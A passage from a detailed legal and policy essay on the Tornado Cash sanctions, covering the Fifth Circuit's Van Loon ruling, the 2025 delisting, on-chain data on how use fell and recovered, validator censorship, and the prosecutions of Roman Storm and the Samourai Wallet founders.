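The users had also argued that the sanctions violated their freedom of speech by making it harder to donate anonymously. Pitman rejected this because the right to give money to a cause doesn't include a right to do it through a particular service. The users dropped the argument on appeal.

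Coin Center, the advocacy group that had criticized Farrell and Schneier's essay, brought a similar case in Florida and lost in October 2023. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Government Blocking of "Tornado Cash" Cryptocurrency-Related Service Was Legal* reprints parts of the decision. Judge T. Kent Wetherell II noted that one plaintiff had described Tornado Cash as part of his "regular rotation of privacy tools", and inferred that the plaintiff had other ways to keep his donations private.

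### The Fifth Circuit's reversal

For forty years, courts had accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. While the users' appeal was pending, the Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright* (2024) and told judges to work out the best reading themselves. The Texas court had relied heavily on such deference when it ruled for the Treasury, which now had to defend its sanctions without it.

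On November 26, 2024, a three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit ruled unanimously for the users in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. Judge Don Willett's opinion covers only the immutable contracts.

1. **The judges owed the Treasury no deference on what "property" means.** Congress hadn't defined the word in the 1977 law, so they looked for its ordinary meaning at the time.
2. **Property has to be something that a person can own.** Willett cited dictionaries from the eighteenth century to the present. He also quoted the Treasury's own brief, which had described property as rights and interests that can be the subject of ownership.
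3. **Nobody can own the pools, because nobody can keep others out of them.** The right to exclude people is among the most basic rights of an owner. After the ceremony in 2020, no one could change or remove the pools, or prevent anyone with an internet connection from using them.
4. **The pools are not contracts.** A contract needs at least two parties, and a person who uses an immutable pool has only software on the other side. Willett rejected Pitman's comparison with a vending machine, whose owner can withdraw the offer.
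5. **The pools are not services.** The Treasury's regulations also list services as property, but a service in this sense involves human effort such as labor or advice. The pools are tools that people use in providing a service.

Willett thought the plain meaning of "property" had already settled the case, but he took the last two steps to show that the Treasury would lose even under its own regulations. Everything on the regulations' list, from bank deposits to patents, is something a person can own, so he read the catch-all at the end, "any other property", as covering only other things that can be owned.

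Willett accepted that the government had good reason to worry about North Korean money laundering. He wrote that the 1977 law was older than the modern internet and that fixing its "blind spots" was a job for Congress.

### Does property need an owner?

The definition in the second step is hard to dispute, and even the Treasury largely agreed with it. The third step, which infers a lack of ownership from a lack of control, is more doubtful.

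Something can be ownable even when no one owns it. An abandoned bicycle has no owner, but whoever picks it up may become its owner. The court said the pools are different because no one can control them, and so no one could ever acquire them. But ownership consists of legal rights, which people often have without practical control. A company still owns a satellite that has stopped responding, even though it can't steer it, switch it off or bring it back.

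A fairly good reply is that the satellite company never gave up its legal rights, whereas Tornado Cash's developers deliberately gave up every power they had over the pools and left the code for anyone to use. That makes the court's conclusion plausible for Tornado Cash, but the conclusion then depends on what the developers did and intended as well as on the code being immutable. Suppose a developer writes an immutable pool that pays 1 percent of every deposit to her own address forever. She can't change the pool or keep anyone out, but she could presumably sell the right to that income. It would be much odder to treat that pool as nobody's property. The Fifth Circuit didn't have to consider such a case because none of the immutable contracts paid their creators anything.

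The judges also noted that the sanctions had not stopped North Koreans from withdrawing their money. This has little to do with whether the pools are property, because sanctions work mainly by restricting whom Americans may deal with. A sanctioned North Korean general's house in Pyongyang is still property, even though the sanctions don't stop him from living in it.

In the argument about contracts, Willett wrote that if the developers had ever made an offer to the public, they revoked it when they made the pools immutable. Normally, a revoked offer is no longer available, but here the same service remained available on the same terms, and the developers could no longer withdraw it. It would be more natural to say that after 2020 nobody was promising anything, so a user who lost money to a bug in a pool would have had no one to accuse of breaking an agreement. The court could conclude from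 this alone that a pool isn't a contract, without treating any offer as revoked.

A different criticism is that the result makes no sense as policy. Moneyness' *Tornado Cash un-OFAC'ed* (2024), a post on a blog about money and payments, imagines a Russian assassin who builds a robot with all his skills and then throws away the keys. The Treasury could sanction the assassin but apparently not the robot, even though both do the same killing. The post calls this an incongruity that needs fixing.

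The example shows the general problem but doesn't quite fit the ruling. A robot is a physical object that someone could capture, lock up and sell, so it would pass the court's test of ownability. But the Treasury would struggle to find a foreigner with an interest in it after the assassin had abandoned it. The sanctions on the pools failed because the court thought the pools weren't property. Machines that nobody controls could therefore escape the 1977 law in two ways, and an amendment that fixed only one would leave the other.

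### Did the fees give the DAO an interest?

Pitman saw the relayer fees as income that the smart contracts generated for the DAO. Willett, writing for the Fifth Circuit, distinguished between the contracts. The fees came from the relayer registry, which was mutable, and went to people who had locked their TORN. The immutable pools paid only users who withdrew their own money. Willett added that the Treasury had no evidence that anyone collecting fees was foreign, or that Tornado Cash as an organization received any fees.

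Willett's account is more precise, but it makes the parts look more independent than they were. Users paid relayers to withdraw money from the pools, so the registry earned fees only because the pools worked. The same developers had designed both.

Whether this kind of dependence amounts to an interest is a question of degree. A hotel next to a public beach makes money from the beach but has no property interest in it. The users had made a similar comparison to a power company that profits from hot weather. Pitman answered that the company may not own the weather but certainly owns its plants and transmission rights. His answer arguably helps the users, because the plants correspond to the relayer registry, which the DAO could control, and the weather corresponds to the pools.

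The Treasury's better argument was that the law refers to "any interest", a phrase courts had read very broadly. In the Holy Land case, Hamas had an interest in the charity's money despite having no legal claim to it. But that money was obviously property. A broad definition of "interest" doesn't help if there is no property to have an interest in, so the Fifth Circuit could decide the case without settling the question of interest. Willett wrote in a footnote that the court took no position on it.

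### What the ruling left open

In *Van Loon* the court ruled on about twenty of the 90 addresses on the list. Levin, McDonald and colleagues, in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*, note that the court did not settle whether the Treasury may still sanction mutable contracts or whether Tornado Cash is an entity at all. Willett's reasoning suggests that the Treasury may sanction mutable contracts, since somebody controls them. The court did not need to decide whether Tornado Cash is an entity, so *Fifth Circuit Overturns OFAC Sanctions Against Crypto Mixer Tornado Cash* (Fintech and Digital Assets, 2024) concluded that its designation as an organization was still in place. The law firm Sidley (2024) likewise called the ruling's formal effects "narrow".

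The Treasury therefore had some room to act. It could have kept the relayer registry on the list, which might have seriously inconvenienced users, since many relied on relayers. It could also have penalized people, which wouldn't have required the pools to be property. The blog Moneyness suggested fining American relayers and sanctioning foreign ones, and doing the same to users who kept making deposits. It argued that every deposit enlarges the crowd in which North Korea can hide, whatever the depositor intends. That would put people like Almeida at risk of a penalty for somebody else's crime, which is hard to justify if they had no better way to protect themselves.

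Sanctions on the website alone would have been easier to get around. RUSI warned in 2023 that if smart contracts were not property, someone could build a new front end that gave people lawful access to the same contracts.

The distinction between mutable and immutable contracts also affects how people write software. Developers often build contracts so that they can replace part of the code later, for instance to repair a security flaw. Davis and Kim warn in *'Smart Contracts' Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* that this practice may bring a DAO's contracts within the Treasury's reach. A developer who wants to avoid sanctions now has a reason to give up the ability to make repairs. Farrell and Schneier had worried about this incentive two years earlier. The incentive would be weaker if the Treasury could designate the people behind a project as an association, but the court left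 that undecided.

### The delisting and the end of the lawsuits

The Treasury did not take the case to the Supreme Court. The Fifth Circuit had sent it back to Pitman with instructions to rule for the users, and in March 2025 the two sides began to argue about what he should do. Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* reports that the Treasury told Pitman that taking Tornado Cash off the list would give the users everything they were entitled to, and reminded him that the appeals court hadn't ruled on mutable contracts or on whether Tornado Cash was an entity.

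On March 21 the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list. OFAC's notice (2025) covers the website and all 90 Ethereum addresses, including mutable contracts that the Fifth Circuit's reasoning didn't protect. The Treasury presented this as its own choice. Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2025) quotes it as saying that it had reviewed the "novel legal and policy issues" raised by sanctions in a changing technological and legal environment. The Treasury also said it would keep monitoring transactions that might benefit North Korea, and WorldECR (2025) reported that it told Americans to "exercise caution" about them.

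Roman Semenov, whom the Treasury had sanctioned as an individual, stayed on the list. The Treasury dropped the cybercrime ground for his designation but kept the one about North Korea. As a result, Americans could lawfully use Tornado Cash but couldn't do business with Semenov, one of its creators.

On the day of the delisting, government lawyers told Pitman in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice* (2025) that the case was "now moot", meaning he had nothing left to decide. The users argued that without a judgment, the Treasury could put Tornado Cash back on the list whenever it liked. A defendant usually can't end a lawsuit by stopping what it was doing if it remains free to start again. Pitman sided with the users in late April. According to Bitcoinist's *Crypto Privacy Victory*, he noted that the government had not promised to leave Tornado Cash alone and had attributed the delisting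 to its own "discretion". He declared the designation unlawful, set it aside and permanently barred the government from enforcing it.

DL News' *Tornado Cash prevails in court as judge bars new sanctions* interpreted the order as a ban on sanctioning Tornado Cash again. The wording quoted by Bitcoinist is a little narrower, because it forbids the government to enforce the designation that Pitman had set aside. If the Treasury issued a new designation limited to the DAO and the mutable contracts, its lawyers could argue that the order didn't apply. The users would no doubt reply that the new designation was in substance the same as the old one.

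Coin Center's appeal was still pending in the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. If that court had agreed with the Treasury, two appeals courts would have disagreed about the same contracts, and the Supreme Court might well have stepped in. Instead, Coin Center and the government ended their dispute in July 2025 (Keely, 2025, *Crypto Group, Treasury Drop 11th Circ. Tornado Cash Case*). CryptoSlate's *US Court vacates Tornado Cash sanctions ruling, orders Florida case dismissal* explains that the delisting had removed Coin Center's claimed injury. Both sides therefore asked the Eleventh Circuit to cancel Wetherell's ruling and send the case back for dismissal, which it did.

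The two trial rulings that treated immutable contracts as property therefore no longer stand. But *Van Loon* binds only the federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Judges elsewhere will probably take it seriously, since no other appeals court has decided the question, but they could reach a different conclusion about another immutable program.

### What Congress would have to change

Willett suggested that Congress might update the 1977 law to cover mixing software. Soon after the ruling, Sidley thought it was unclear whether the incoming Trump administration would ask for that power. The Treasury later delisted Tornado Cash, including the parts it might have kept under sanctions, which doesn't suggest that the administration was eager to have it.

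The amendment would be hard to draft. Congress could let the Treasury ban Americans from sending transactions to a listed program whether or not the program is anyone's property. But the 1977 law is about foreign threats and lets the Treasury block only property in which a foreigner has an interest, and an ownerless program has no nationality. If Congress instead let the Treasury list any software that sanctioned foreigners rely on, the power would extend to Ethereum itself and to much ordinary software. A narrower rule might require that a program mainly serves to hide the origin of money, or that criminals account for a large share of its use, but the Treasury would then need better figures than the ones it published in 2022.

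A law explicitly aimed at software would also revive the free speech argument. Pitman rejected that argument in 2023, partly because the sanctions covered transactions and left people free to study and teach the code. The users didn't appeal that part of his decision, so the Fifth Circuit never considered the argument.

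## What the sanctions did to the use of Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash's pools kept working throughout its 31 months on the American sanctions list, but most people stopped using them within weeks. Usage rose sharply in the first full month after the Treasury lifted the sanctions, which is fairly good evidence that the sanctions had kept people away. But fewer people use the pools than before the sanctions, and a handful of large depositors supply a much larger share of the money.

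### How far use fell

Researchers can count every deposit and withdrawal exactly, but they can't tell whether two wallets belong to the same person.

*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compares average weekly use of Tornado Cash's Ether pools on Ethereum before and after August 8, 2022, using transactions from January 2020 to December 2023. Weekly deposits fell from about 1,184 to 307, withdrawals from about 1,093 to 341, and the number of new addresses making a deposit from roughly 297 to 70. All three were still low when the data ended.

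Other estimates of the fall range from 68 to 97 percent. The lowest is from the analytics firm Chainalysis, reported in Blockworks' *OFAC Sanctions’ Impact on Crypto Crime a Mixed Bag, Chainalysis Finds*, and the highest is from *Crypto privacy after sanctions*, by the Cambridge researchers Wu and Bear (2026). The others come from the academic paper *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022); *Tornado Cash is coming back?*, by the data company Bitquery; and *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, a University of Zurich study by Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025).

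| Source | What it counts | Period after the sanctions | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, in Blockworks | Money coming in | 30 days | 68% |
| Brownworth and colleagues | Weekly deposits and withdrawals | 17 months | 72% |
| *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* | Daily deposits | About 8 weeks | 83% |
| Bitquery | Deposits | 2 months | About 90% |
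| Cristodaro and colleagues | Weekly deposits and withdrawals on three blockchains | 1 month | Over 90% |
| Wu and Bear | Daily transactions in the original pools | "Immediate" effect | 97% |

Much of the difference between the estimates comes from their starting points. The New York Fed average goes back to early 2020, when Tornado Cash was new and small, whereas Bitquery's baseline is the busy months just before the sanctions. In Bitquery's quarterly figures, deposits of Ether fell from 22,498 in the second quarter of 2022 to 3,004 in the fourth, a drop of 87 percent. The 97 percent figure is hard to reconcile with any of the other counts.

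### Why people stopped using a program that still worked

Americans risked a penalty if they used the pools, but use fell too much and too widely for that to be the only reason. Much of the fall seems to have come through companies and individuals who stood between users and the contracts.

The main Tornado Cash websites went offline, and some large exchanges began blocking transactions with the listed addresses. Brownworth and colleagues thought both changes had probably reduced use. GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, suspended the project's accounts, then restored the code in September 2022 after the Treasury confirmed that Americans could share it. Cristodaro and colleagues add that popular wallet programs removed access to Tornado Cash or displayed warnings, and that firms that pass users' transactions to the network refused to handle those involving Tornado Cash.

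The relayers who send withdrawals for users also faced risks from the sanctions. Three of the largest stopped within days of the announcement, one on the same day, and seven of the ten largest never returned, according to Bitquery. But withdrawals through relayers continued because nearly 2,000 relayers were active at some point during the sanctions.

Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, quickly froze the USDC held at the listed addresses, while Tether at first declined to freeze its own stablecoin, USDT, without a request from the authorities. Bitquery found that the dollar-stablecoin pools went two years without a deposit. It presumably means the USDC and USDT pools, since it also records deposits of another stablecoin, DAI, in this period. If so, the USDT pools received no new money even though Tether had initially declined to freeze the token. But the two tokens account for only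 about $3 million of deposits over seven years, compared with $13 billion of Ether, so the issuers' decisions can explain very little of the overall fall.

The sanctions also reduced the use of Tornado Cash on blockchains with weaker ties to American companies. On BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, where Tornado Cash had separate pools, Cristodaro and colleagues found nearly the same percentage decline as on Ethereum. They suggest this was partly because people use the same wallet programs on all three blockchains, so a restriction built into a wallet applied on each of them.

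### Validators only delayed the transactions

A transaction takes effect only once validators add it to the blockchain in a batch called a block. If every validator had left out Tornado Cash transactions, no one could have used the pools.

When the sanctions began, miners still did the job on Ethereum that validators do now. Ethermine, the mining pool that had processed the most Tornado Cash transactions, stopped handling deposits and withdrawals for Tornado Cash. Ethereum switched to validators a month later. For most blocks now, a specialist firm called a builder chooses the transactions and assembles the block. An intermediary called a relay passes it to the validator whose turn it is, called the proposer. The proposer picks one of the blocks on offer, usually knowing who built it and what it pays but not what is in it.

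The operators of several relays promised to leave out sanctioned transactions. In November 2022 about 80 percent of Ethereum's blocks came through these relays, but the share later fell to 27 percent as validators switched to other relays, according to The Block's *Ethereum's OFAC-compliant blocks fall to 27%*. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (Heimbach, Kiffer and colleagues, 2023) found that every relay let some sanctioned transactions through, including those whose operators had promised to block them. When the Treasury added addresses on November 8, 2022, one of the main relays took two days to update its blacklist.

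Even a very large boycott by validators delays a transaction only briefly unless it is complete. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds. If each block independently has a probability *c* of leaving out a transaction, the transaction waits an average of 1/(1 − *c*) blocks. With 80 percent of validators refusing to include it, the average wait is five blocks, or about a minute, which is the estimate Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave in Blockworks' *Is Ethereum Censorship a Concern Post-Merge?*. With 99 percent refusing, the wait is 20 minutes. *SoK* (2022), a survey of research on how transactions get into blocks, measured a median wait of 14.93 seconds for sanctioned transactions, compared with 8.87 seconds for ordinary ones.

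Validators could have gone further by rejecting any block that contained a sanctioned transaction, whoever proposed it. This would have split the blockchain, and Brownworth and colleagues saw no attempt to do it.

Builders changed their behavior most, a year after the designation. In August 2023, when the Texas court upheld the sanctions, several large builders suddenly stopped including Tornado Cash transactions. By the end of the month, builders responsible for 89 percent of blocks were leaving them out. Nearly all the remaining transactions went through a single firm, Titan Builder, which had built about a tenth of Ethereum's blocks since it started that February. By the formula above, a user would still have waited less than two minutes. But the service now depended heavily on one company, and the New York Fed economists saw this as a sign that Ethereum's resistance to censorship is fragile.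 They also thought the timing showed that builders had been waiting for a court to rule on whether the sanctions were lawful.

Proposers hardly changed their behavior. The ten largest kept the same policy from month to month, according to *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), a post on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics. The two largest, which together proposed about 40 percent of blocks, continued to accept blocks that contained Tornado Cash transactions. Because these blocks paid fees 15 to 23 percent lower than others, the post concludes that the big proposers accepted them on principle. Indifference seems at least as likely to me, because a company that never thinks about sanctions and lets its software take the best offer each time would behave the same way.

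### Who left and who stayed

Lawful users probably left at a higher rate than criminals. Wu and Bear found that before the sanctions, about 14 percent of depositors had received their money from a centralized exchange, a company that normally checks its customers' identities. Afterwards, less than 3 percent had. Some of this drop must reflect the exchanges' own blocks, but it is consistent with lawful users leaving first.

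In the eight weeks after the sanctions were announced, 487 addresses still deposited about 47,000 Ether into Tornado Cash, according to *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy*. The average was 97 Ether per address, then worth nearly $130,000.

Many hackers also kept using Tornado Cash. Wu and Bear cite a 2025 study that found attackers used it in 78 percent of security incidents on Ethereum up to the middle of that year. They also write that the most sophisticated criminals had largely given up mixers by then. Both can be true, because the 78 percent is a share of incidents rather than of money, and a few groups carry out most of the largest thefts. Without a comparable figure from before the sanctions, it is impossible to say how much hackers changed their habits.

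Sanctions do not necessarily deter people from using a service just because it has an operator. The United States sanctioned Garantex, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Russia, four months before it sanctioned Tornado Cash. Garantex was an ordinary company, but its average monthly inflows more than doubled after it was sanctioned, according to the Chainalysis figures in Blockworks. Presumably most of its customers had little to fear from American law.

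### Why a smaller crowd gives less privacy

If 1,000 people have each put one deposit in a pool, an onlooker who sees a withdrawal has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing whose it is. If 990 of them leave, the chance rises to 1 in 10. Each person who leaves makes the service less private for those who remain, which gives them a reason to leave too. Cristodaro and colleagues compare this to a bank run.

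The amount of Ether in Tornado Cash's pools fell from about 214,000 to 88,000 during the quarter in which the sanctions began, then rose to 146,000 by March 2025. Brownworth and colleagues saw the start of this recovery and concluded that Tornado Cash was still usable as a privacy tool, especially in the smaller pools.

Yet the number of unclaimed deposits overstates a pool's privacy if a few people made most of them. Suppose a pool contains 100 deposits and 90 belong to one person. An onlooker who works this out can attribute a random withdrawal to that person and be right nine times out of ten, while the other depositors are hidden among only ten deposits. The New York Fed economists recognized this problem and thought that the low number of new addresses had weakened privacy even as the pools refilled.

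### After the ruling and the delisting

The appeals court ruling of November 2024 had no obvious effect on use. The designation was still formally in force, and people seem to have waited for the Treasury to lift it. In April 2025, the first full month after the delisting, deposits rose by 69 percent and the number of depositing wallets by 134 percent. These figures and those in the table come from Bitquery, which tracked the Ethereum pools until August 12, 2026.

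| Quarter | Deposits of Ether | Amount deposited (Ether) | Left in the pools (Ether) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, second | 22,498 | 609,614 | 213,623 |
| 2022, fourth | 3,004 | 63,200 | 100,862 |
| 2024, fourth | 3,827 | 89,037 | 149,228 |
| 2025, first | 4,398 | 61,573 | 146,048 |
| 2025, second | 9,520 | 195,035 | 153,816 |
| 2025, fourth | 17,488 | 323,238 | 316,375 |
| 2026, second | 13,260 | 174,869 | 232,024 |

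Cristodaro and colleagues appear to contradict this. The main text of their study, whose data end on June 19, 2025, reports no rebound on any of the three blockchains, although the abstract mentions a limited one. But their count of 201,751 deposits in the Ethereum pools nearly matches Bitquery's total of 203,137 by the end of that June. Bitquery had counted only 193,617 by the end of March, so their data must contain the same rebound on Ethereum. Their data also conflict with their claim that balances kept falling, since their totals imply that about 148,000 Ether remained in the Ethereum pools.

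July 2026 was the busiest month in Tornado Cash's history, with 11,419 deposits. Nearly two-thirds of them went into the smallest pool, which takes 0.1 Ether at a time, and those small deposits made up 0.6 percent of the money deposited. The number of people using the service, as far as it can be estimated from wallets, is about a third lower than before the sanctions. The hundred largest depositors now supply 42 percent of the Ether, up from 24 percent.

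Single operators account for some of the busiest days. About a third of the Ether deposited in the fourth quarter of 2025 arrived on November 5, the largest day up to then. Sixteen new wallets, which Bitquery thinks were acting together, made most of that day's deposits. On July 23, 2026, one hacker deposited $44 million of the day's $57 million, according to The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Logs 968 Deposits in Busiest Day of 2026, L2Beat Says* (2026).

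### Were the sanctions the cause?

The timing strongly suggests that the sanctions reduced the use of Tornado Cash. The price of TORN, the governance token, peaked the day before the announcement and fell by about 60 percent over the next few days, so traders evidently hadn't expected the sanctions. Use then fell on all three blockchains in the same week and jumped on Ethereum just after the delisting. However, several other explanations are possible.

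Deposits to Tornado Cash did not consistently fall with cryptocurrency prices, whose decline in 2022 might have reduced all kinds of activity. The average price of Ether implied by Bitquery's table dropped from about $4,100 in late 2021 to $2,300 in the second quarter of 2022, while deposits rose by half. After the delisting, deposits more than doubled in a quarter when Ether was cheaper than in the previous quarter.

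Dutch police arrested one of the developers in Amsterdam within days of the designation, which could have scared users by itself. The recovery helps to separate the effect of the arrest from that of the sanctions, because when use rebounded in 2025, the sanctions had ended but the criminal cases against developers were still going on.

Some Tornado Cash users moved to other services. Railgun, a rival that screens deposits against lists of suspicious addresses, grew from 13 percent of mixer transactions on Ethereum in 2022 to 71 percent in 2025, according to Wu and Bear. But average daily transactions across all of Ethereum's privacy services fell by 48 percent, so switching between them doesn't explain the whole change. The 48 percent figure somewhat overstates the decline because it leaves out activity that moved to cheaper networks connected to Ethereum.

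Cristodaro and colleagues note that a proper test would need a similar mixer that the sanctions didn't affect, and none seems to exist. The growth since mid-2025 is also weaker evidence than the jump in April, because so much of the later money came from a few large depositors. *The TOP Takeover* (2026), by TRM Labs, another analytics firm, estimates that Tornado Cash's share of all mixing fell to about 16 percent after the designation and passed 40 percent by late 2025.

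Any fall in use from December 2026 onwards will have a cause other than the sanctions. On December 6 the Ethereum Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the blockchain's development, warned that the cryptography in Tornado Cash was no longer secure and told users to withdraw their money. Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets were safe, as Abrams (2026) reported in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*. Nobody can repair Tornado Cash's pools, because their code cannot be changed. By the next day users had taken out $28.5 million of the roughly $460 million in them, according to Harrison (2026) in *Tornado Cash users withdraw $28M of ETH since BN256 cryptography warning*.

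### The costs to lawful users

Lawful users lost a way to keep their payments private, and Americans with money in the pools needed a license to withdraw it. The number of people affected depends on how much of the activity was lawful. Nadler and Schär estimated that about 70 percent of the volume before the sanctions was not illicit, in a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study cited by Wu and Bear. Chainalysis found that 10.5 percent of the funds were stolen, according to Blockworks' *Decentralized or Not, Officials Say Tornado Cash Responsible for Illicit Activity*.

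The Treasury had said that people used Tornado Cash to launder more than $7 billion. According to Bitquery, users had deposited a total of about $7.4 billion in Ether by the end of June 2022. The Treasury's number is therefore close to the total for all users, lawful or not, and can't be a serious estimate of laundering.

Defenders of the sanctions usually argue that they reduced laundering enough to justify these harms. A rough calculation gives this some support. People deposited about 1.69 million Ether in the year to June 2022 and 308,000 in the year from October 2022. If 30 percent of the earlier deposits were criminal, as Nadler and Schär's estimate implies, criminals deposited about 508,000 Ether that year. Laundering through the pools then fell by 39 percent even if every later deposit was criminal. With the Chainalysis figure, the earlier criminal deposits would be only 178,000 Ether,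 and laundering could in theory have increased. But that figure covers only stolen funds, so it probably understates the criminal share.

Neither calculation shows whether criminals laundered less money overall, because some moved to other services and none of these studies measured how much they laundered there.

Cristodaro and colleagues suggest that governments could blacklist particular addresses and give lawful depositors a way to recover their money. This would spare innocent users but also leave criminals with more users to hide among.

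## Prosecuting the people who wrote the software

Prosecutors in the United States and the Netherlands charged the people who built Tornado Cash. The charges didn't require prosecutors to show that anyone owned the code. A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in 2024, and an American jury convicted Roman Storm of a lesser crime in 2025. The third founder, Roman Semenov, has not stood trial.

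### The case against Roman Storm

Federal agents arrested Storm in Washington State in August 2023. The IRS announcement, *Tornado Cash founders charged with money laundering and sanctions violations* (2023), lists three charges against him and Semenov. All three are for conspiracy, an agreement to commit a crime, so prosecutors did not have to prove that Storm moved any stolen money himself.

| Conspiracy to | What the founders allegedly agreed to do | Maximum sentence | Verdict on Storm |
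|---|---|---|---|
| Launder money | Help criminals hide where their money came from | 20 years | Jury deadlocked |
| Violate sanctions | Deal with the Lazarus Group, North Korea's hackers | 20 years | Jury deadlocked |
| Operate an unlicensed money transmitting business | Run a business that moved other people's money illegally | 5 years | Guilty |

Because the pools were immutable, Storm couldn't have kept the Lazarus Group out of them in 2022. Prosecutors therefore defined Tornado Cash as the whole service, made up of the website, the contracts and the network of relayers, and argued that the founders still ran much of it.

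The website was the clearest example. The founders paid for its hosting, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Tornado Cash Charges Set Stage for Clash Over Control*. Prosecutors also pointed to the founders' holdings of the governance token, TORN, and to what the indictment, quoted in the DeFi Education Fund's *US v. Storm*, calls "maintaining the relayer algorithm". This algorithm chose a relayer for each user and favored relayers who had locked up more TORN. That gave relayers a reason to buy the token, and the founders owned a lot of it. The founders eventually cashed out more than $12 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*.

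The founders also changed the website in 2022 so they could announce that they were complying with sanctions. According to prosecutors, they agreed in private chats that the change wouldn't work. The chats are damaging evidence about what Storm knew, and they concern a part of the service he controlled. They are weaker evidence that he could have stopped the hackers, since anyone could have bypassed even a better filter on the website and used the pools directly.

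Storm's lawyers replied that he had written and released privacy software, that users kept control of their own money throughout, and that he had no agreement with any criminal. They also denied that he had profited from criminals' use of the pools. The pools paid the founders nothing, but heavier use made TORN more attractive, so the founders could gain from that use, including criminal use, without charging a fee.

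### Does "money transmitting" require control of the money?

Bitcoin Fog, an older mixer, is an example of the ordinary case. Customers sent it bitcoin, and its operator sent different bitcoin back. In between, the operator held the money and could have stolen it, which is why L33tz and Baydakova, writing for the news site The Rage, call it a "custodial" mixer. In 2024 a jury in Washington, D.C., convicted Roman Sterlingov of running it, and he was sentenced to 150 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of ‘Bitcoin Fog’ Sentenced to More Than 12 Years in Prison*. Sterlingov's defense was that he had been a customer, so the trial was mostly about who the operator was. Whether such an operator would be transmitting money was much less controversial.

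Only someone with the right password could take money out of a Tornado Cash pool, so no operator controlled users' money. Its founders were money transmitters under some legal texts but not others.

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) is the Treasury bureau that decides which businesses must register as money transmitters. Under its 2019 guidance on cryptocurrency, the treatment of a wallet provider depends partly on whether it has "total independent control" over the customer's money. A company that provides anonymity by accepting customers' money and passing it on must register. A company that only supplies anonymity software need not, because FinCEN considers suppliers of tools to be "engaged in trade and not money transmission".

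The guidance was less reassuring about programs that run on a blockchain. Under the guidance, if such a program transmits money, its owners or operators may have to register. A developer in 2019 could reasonably have concluded that publishing a mixer was safe, but would have had more reason to worry about operating one.

The criminal law, Section 1960 of the federal criminal code, is broader. It defines money transmitting as "transferring funds on behalf of the public by any and all means" and doesn't mention control. Prosecutors initially charged Storm under two parts of it. One prohibits running a money transmitting business without registering it with FinCEN. The other prohibits knowingly transmitting criminal money, whether or not the business is registered.

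In September 2024 Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss the charges against Storm in Manhattan. She held that the criminal law applies to a defendant who played some role in facilitating and transferring the funds, even without controlling them, according to the law firm Fenwick's *Crypto Litigation and Enforcement*. Prosecutors had argued that something can be transferred without being controlled, as when a frying pan transfers heat to food.

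Coin Center's *The disappointing denial of Tornado dev's motion to dismiss* objects that Failla interpreted the wrong text. The registration law creates no duties by itself. It lets the Treasury decide who must register, so a judge has to look at the Treasury's regulations. Coin Center considers those regulations ambiguous and thinks Failla should therefore have read them in Storm's favor. Coin Center had filed a brief supporting Storm, but its objection is a good one on registration. It would be harsh to imprison someone for not registering when the agency that keeps the register had suggested that people like him didn't need to.

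In May 2025 prosecutors dropped the registration theory, which left only the charge of knowingly transmitting criminal money. Coin Center had conceded that this charge might survive because it doesn't depend on the regulations.

That still leaves the question of what "transmitting" means. The frying pan example shows that a thing can transfer something without controlling it, but the pan's manufacturer isn't the person cooking with it. Section 1960's examples include wires, checks and couriers, which suggest a business that handles each payment. But a strict requirement of control might exclude people who plainly take part in payments. For example, a Tornado Cash relayer submits each withdrawal and earns a fee for it, but can send the money only where the user has chosen.

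Failla's reading has the opposite problem because it could also cover internet providers, Ethereum's validators and the makers of wallet software, who all play some role in transferring funds. Only the knowledge requirement would then separate the innocent from the guilty, and it is common knowledge that criminals use Ethereum. A more workable test might be whether the defendant did something for particular transfers while knowing that they involved criminal money. Storm's work on the website and relayer system might meet that test, but writing the pools in 2019 would not.

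Harris (2026), in *Second Circuit Affirms Broad Interpretation Of Federal Money Transmitter Laws*, reports that the Second Circuit, whose decisions bind Failla, later held that swapping bitcoin for cash in person may count as money transmitting. The ruling supports a broad reading of the law, but it doesn't settle whether a transmitter must control the money, because a person who hands over cash controls it first.

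Storm also argued that the First Amendment protected his code. Failla rejected this because the charges concerned what the code did, not what it expressed. The Second Circuit had drawn the same distinction in a 2001 case about software for copying DVDs. Coin Center argues that the Second Circuit abandoned this approach in a later decision about the sale of prescription data, which the Supreme Court upheld. That claim seems too strong, since Coin Center admits that no court explicitly overruled the 2001 decision, and prescription data, unlike Storm's code, doesn't move money.

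### Samourai Wallet

Samourai Wallet, a bitcoin app with mixing features, falls between Bitcoin Fog and Tornado Cash in how much control its founders had. Users kept their own keys, so the founders, Keonne Rodriguez and William Lonergan Hill, couldn't take users' money. But according to the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Keonne Rodriguez and William Lonergan Hill*, the company ran a central server that arranged the mixes, and the founders earned millions of dollars in fees. The mixing stopped when the authorities seized the server in April 2024.

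In 2025 the prosecutors disclosed that they had asked FinCEN staff about Samourai months before charging its founders. Two officials had told them that Samourai probably didn't count as a money transmitter under the guidance, because it never had custody of users' money. The defense said that prosecutors should have revealed this much earlier. The prosecutors replied that the officials had only given their own informal views. But if FinCEN's own staff thought Samourai probably didn't have to register, the founders could hardly have been expected to know that it did.

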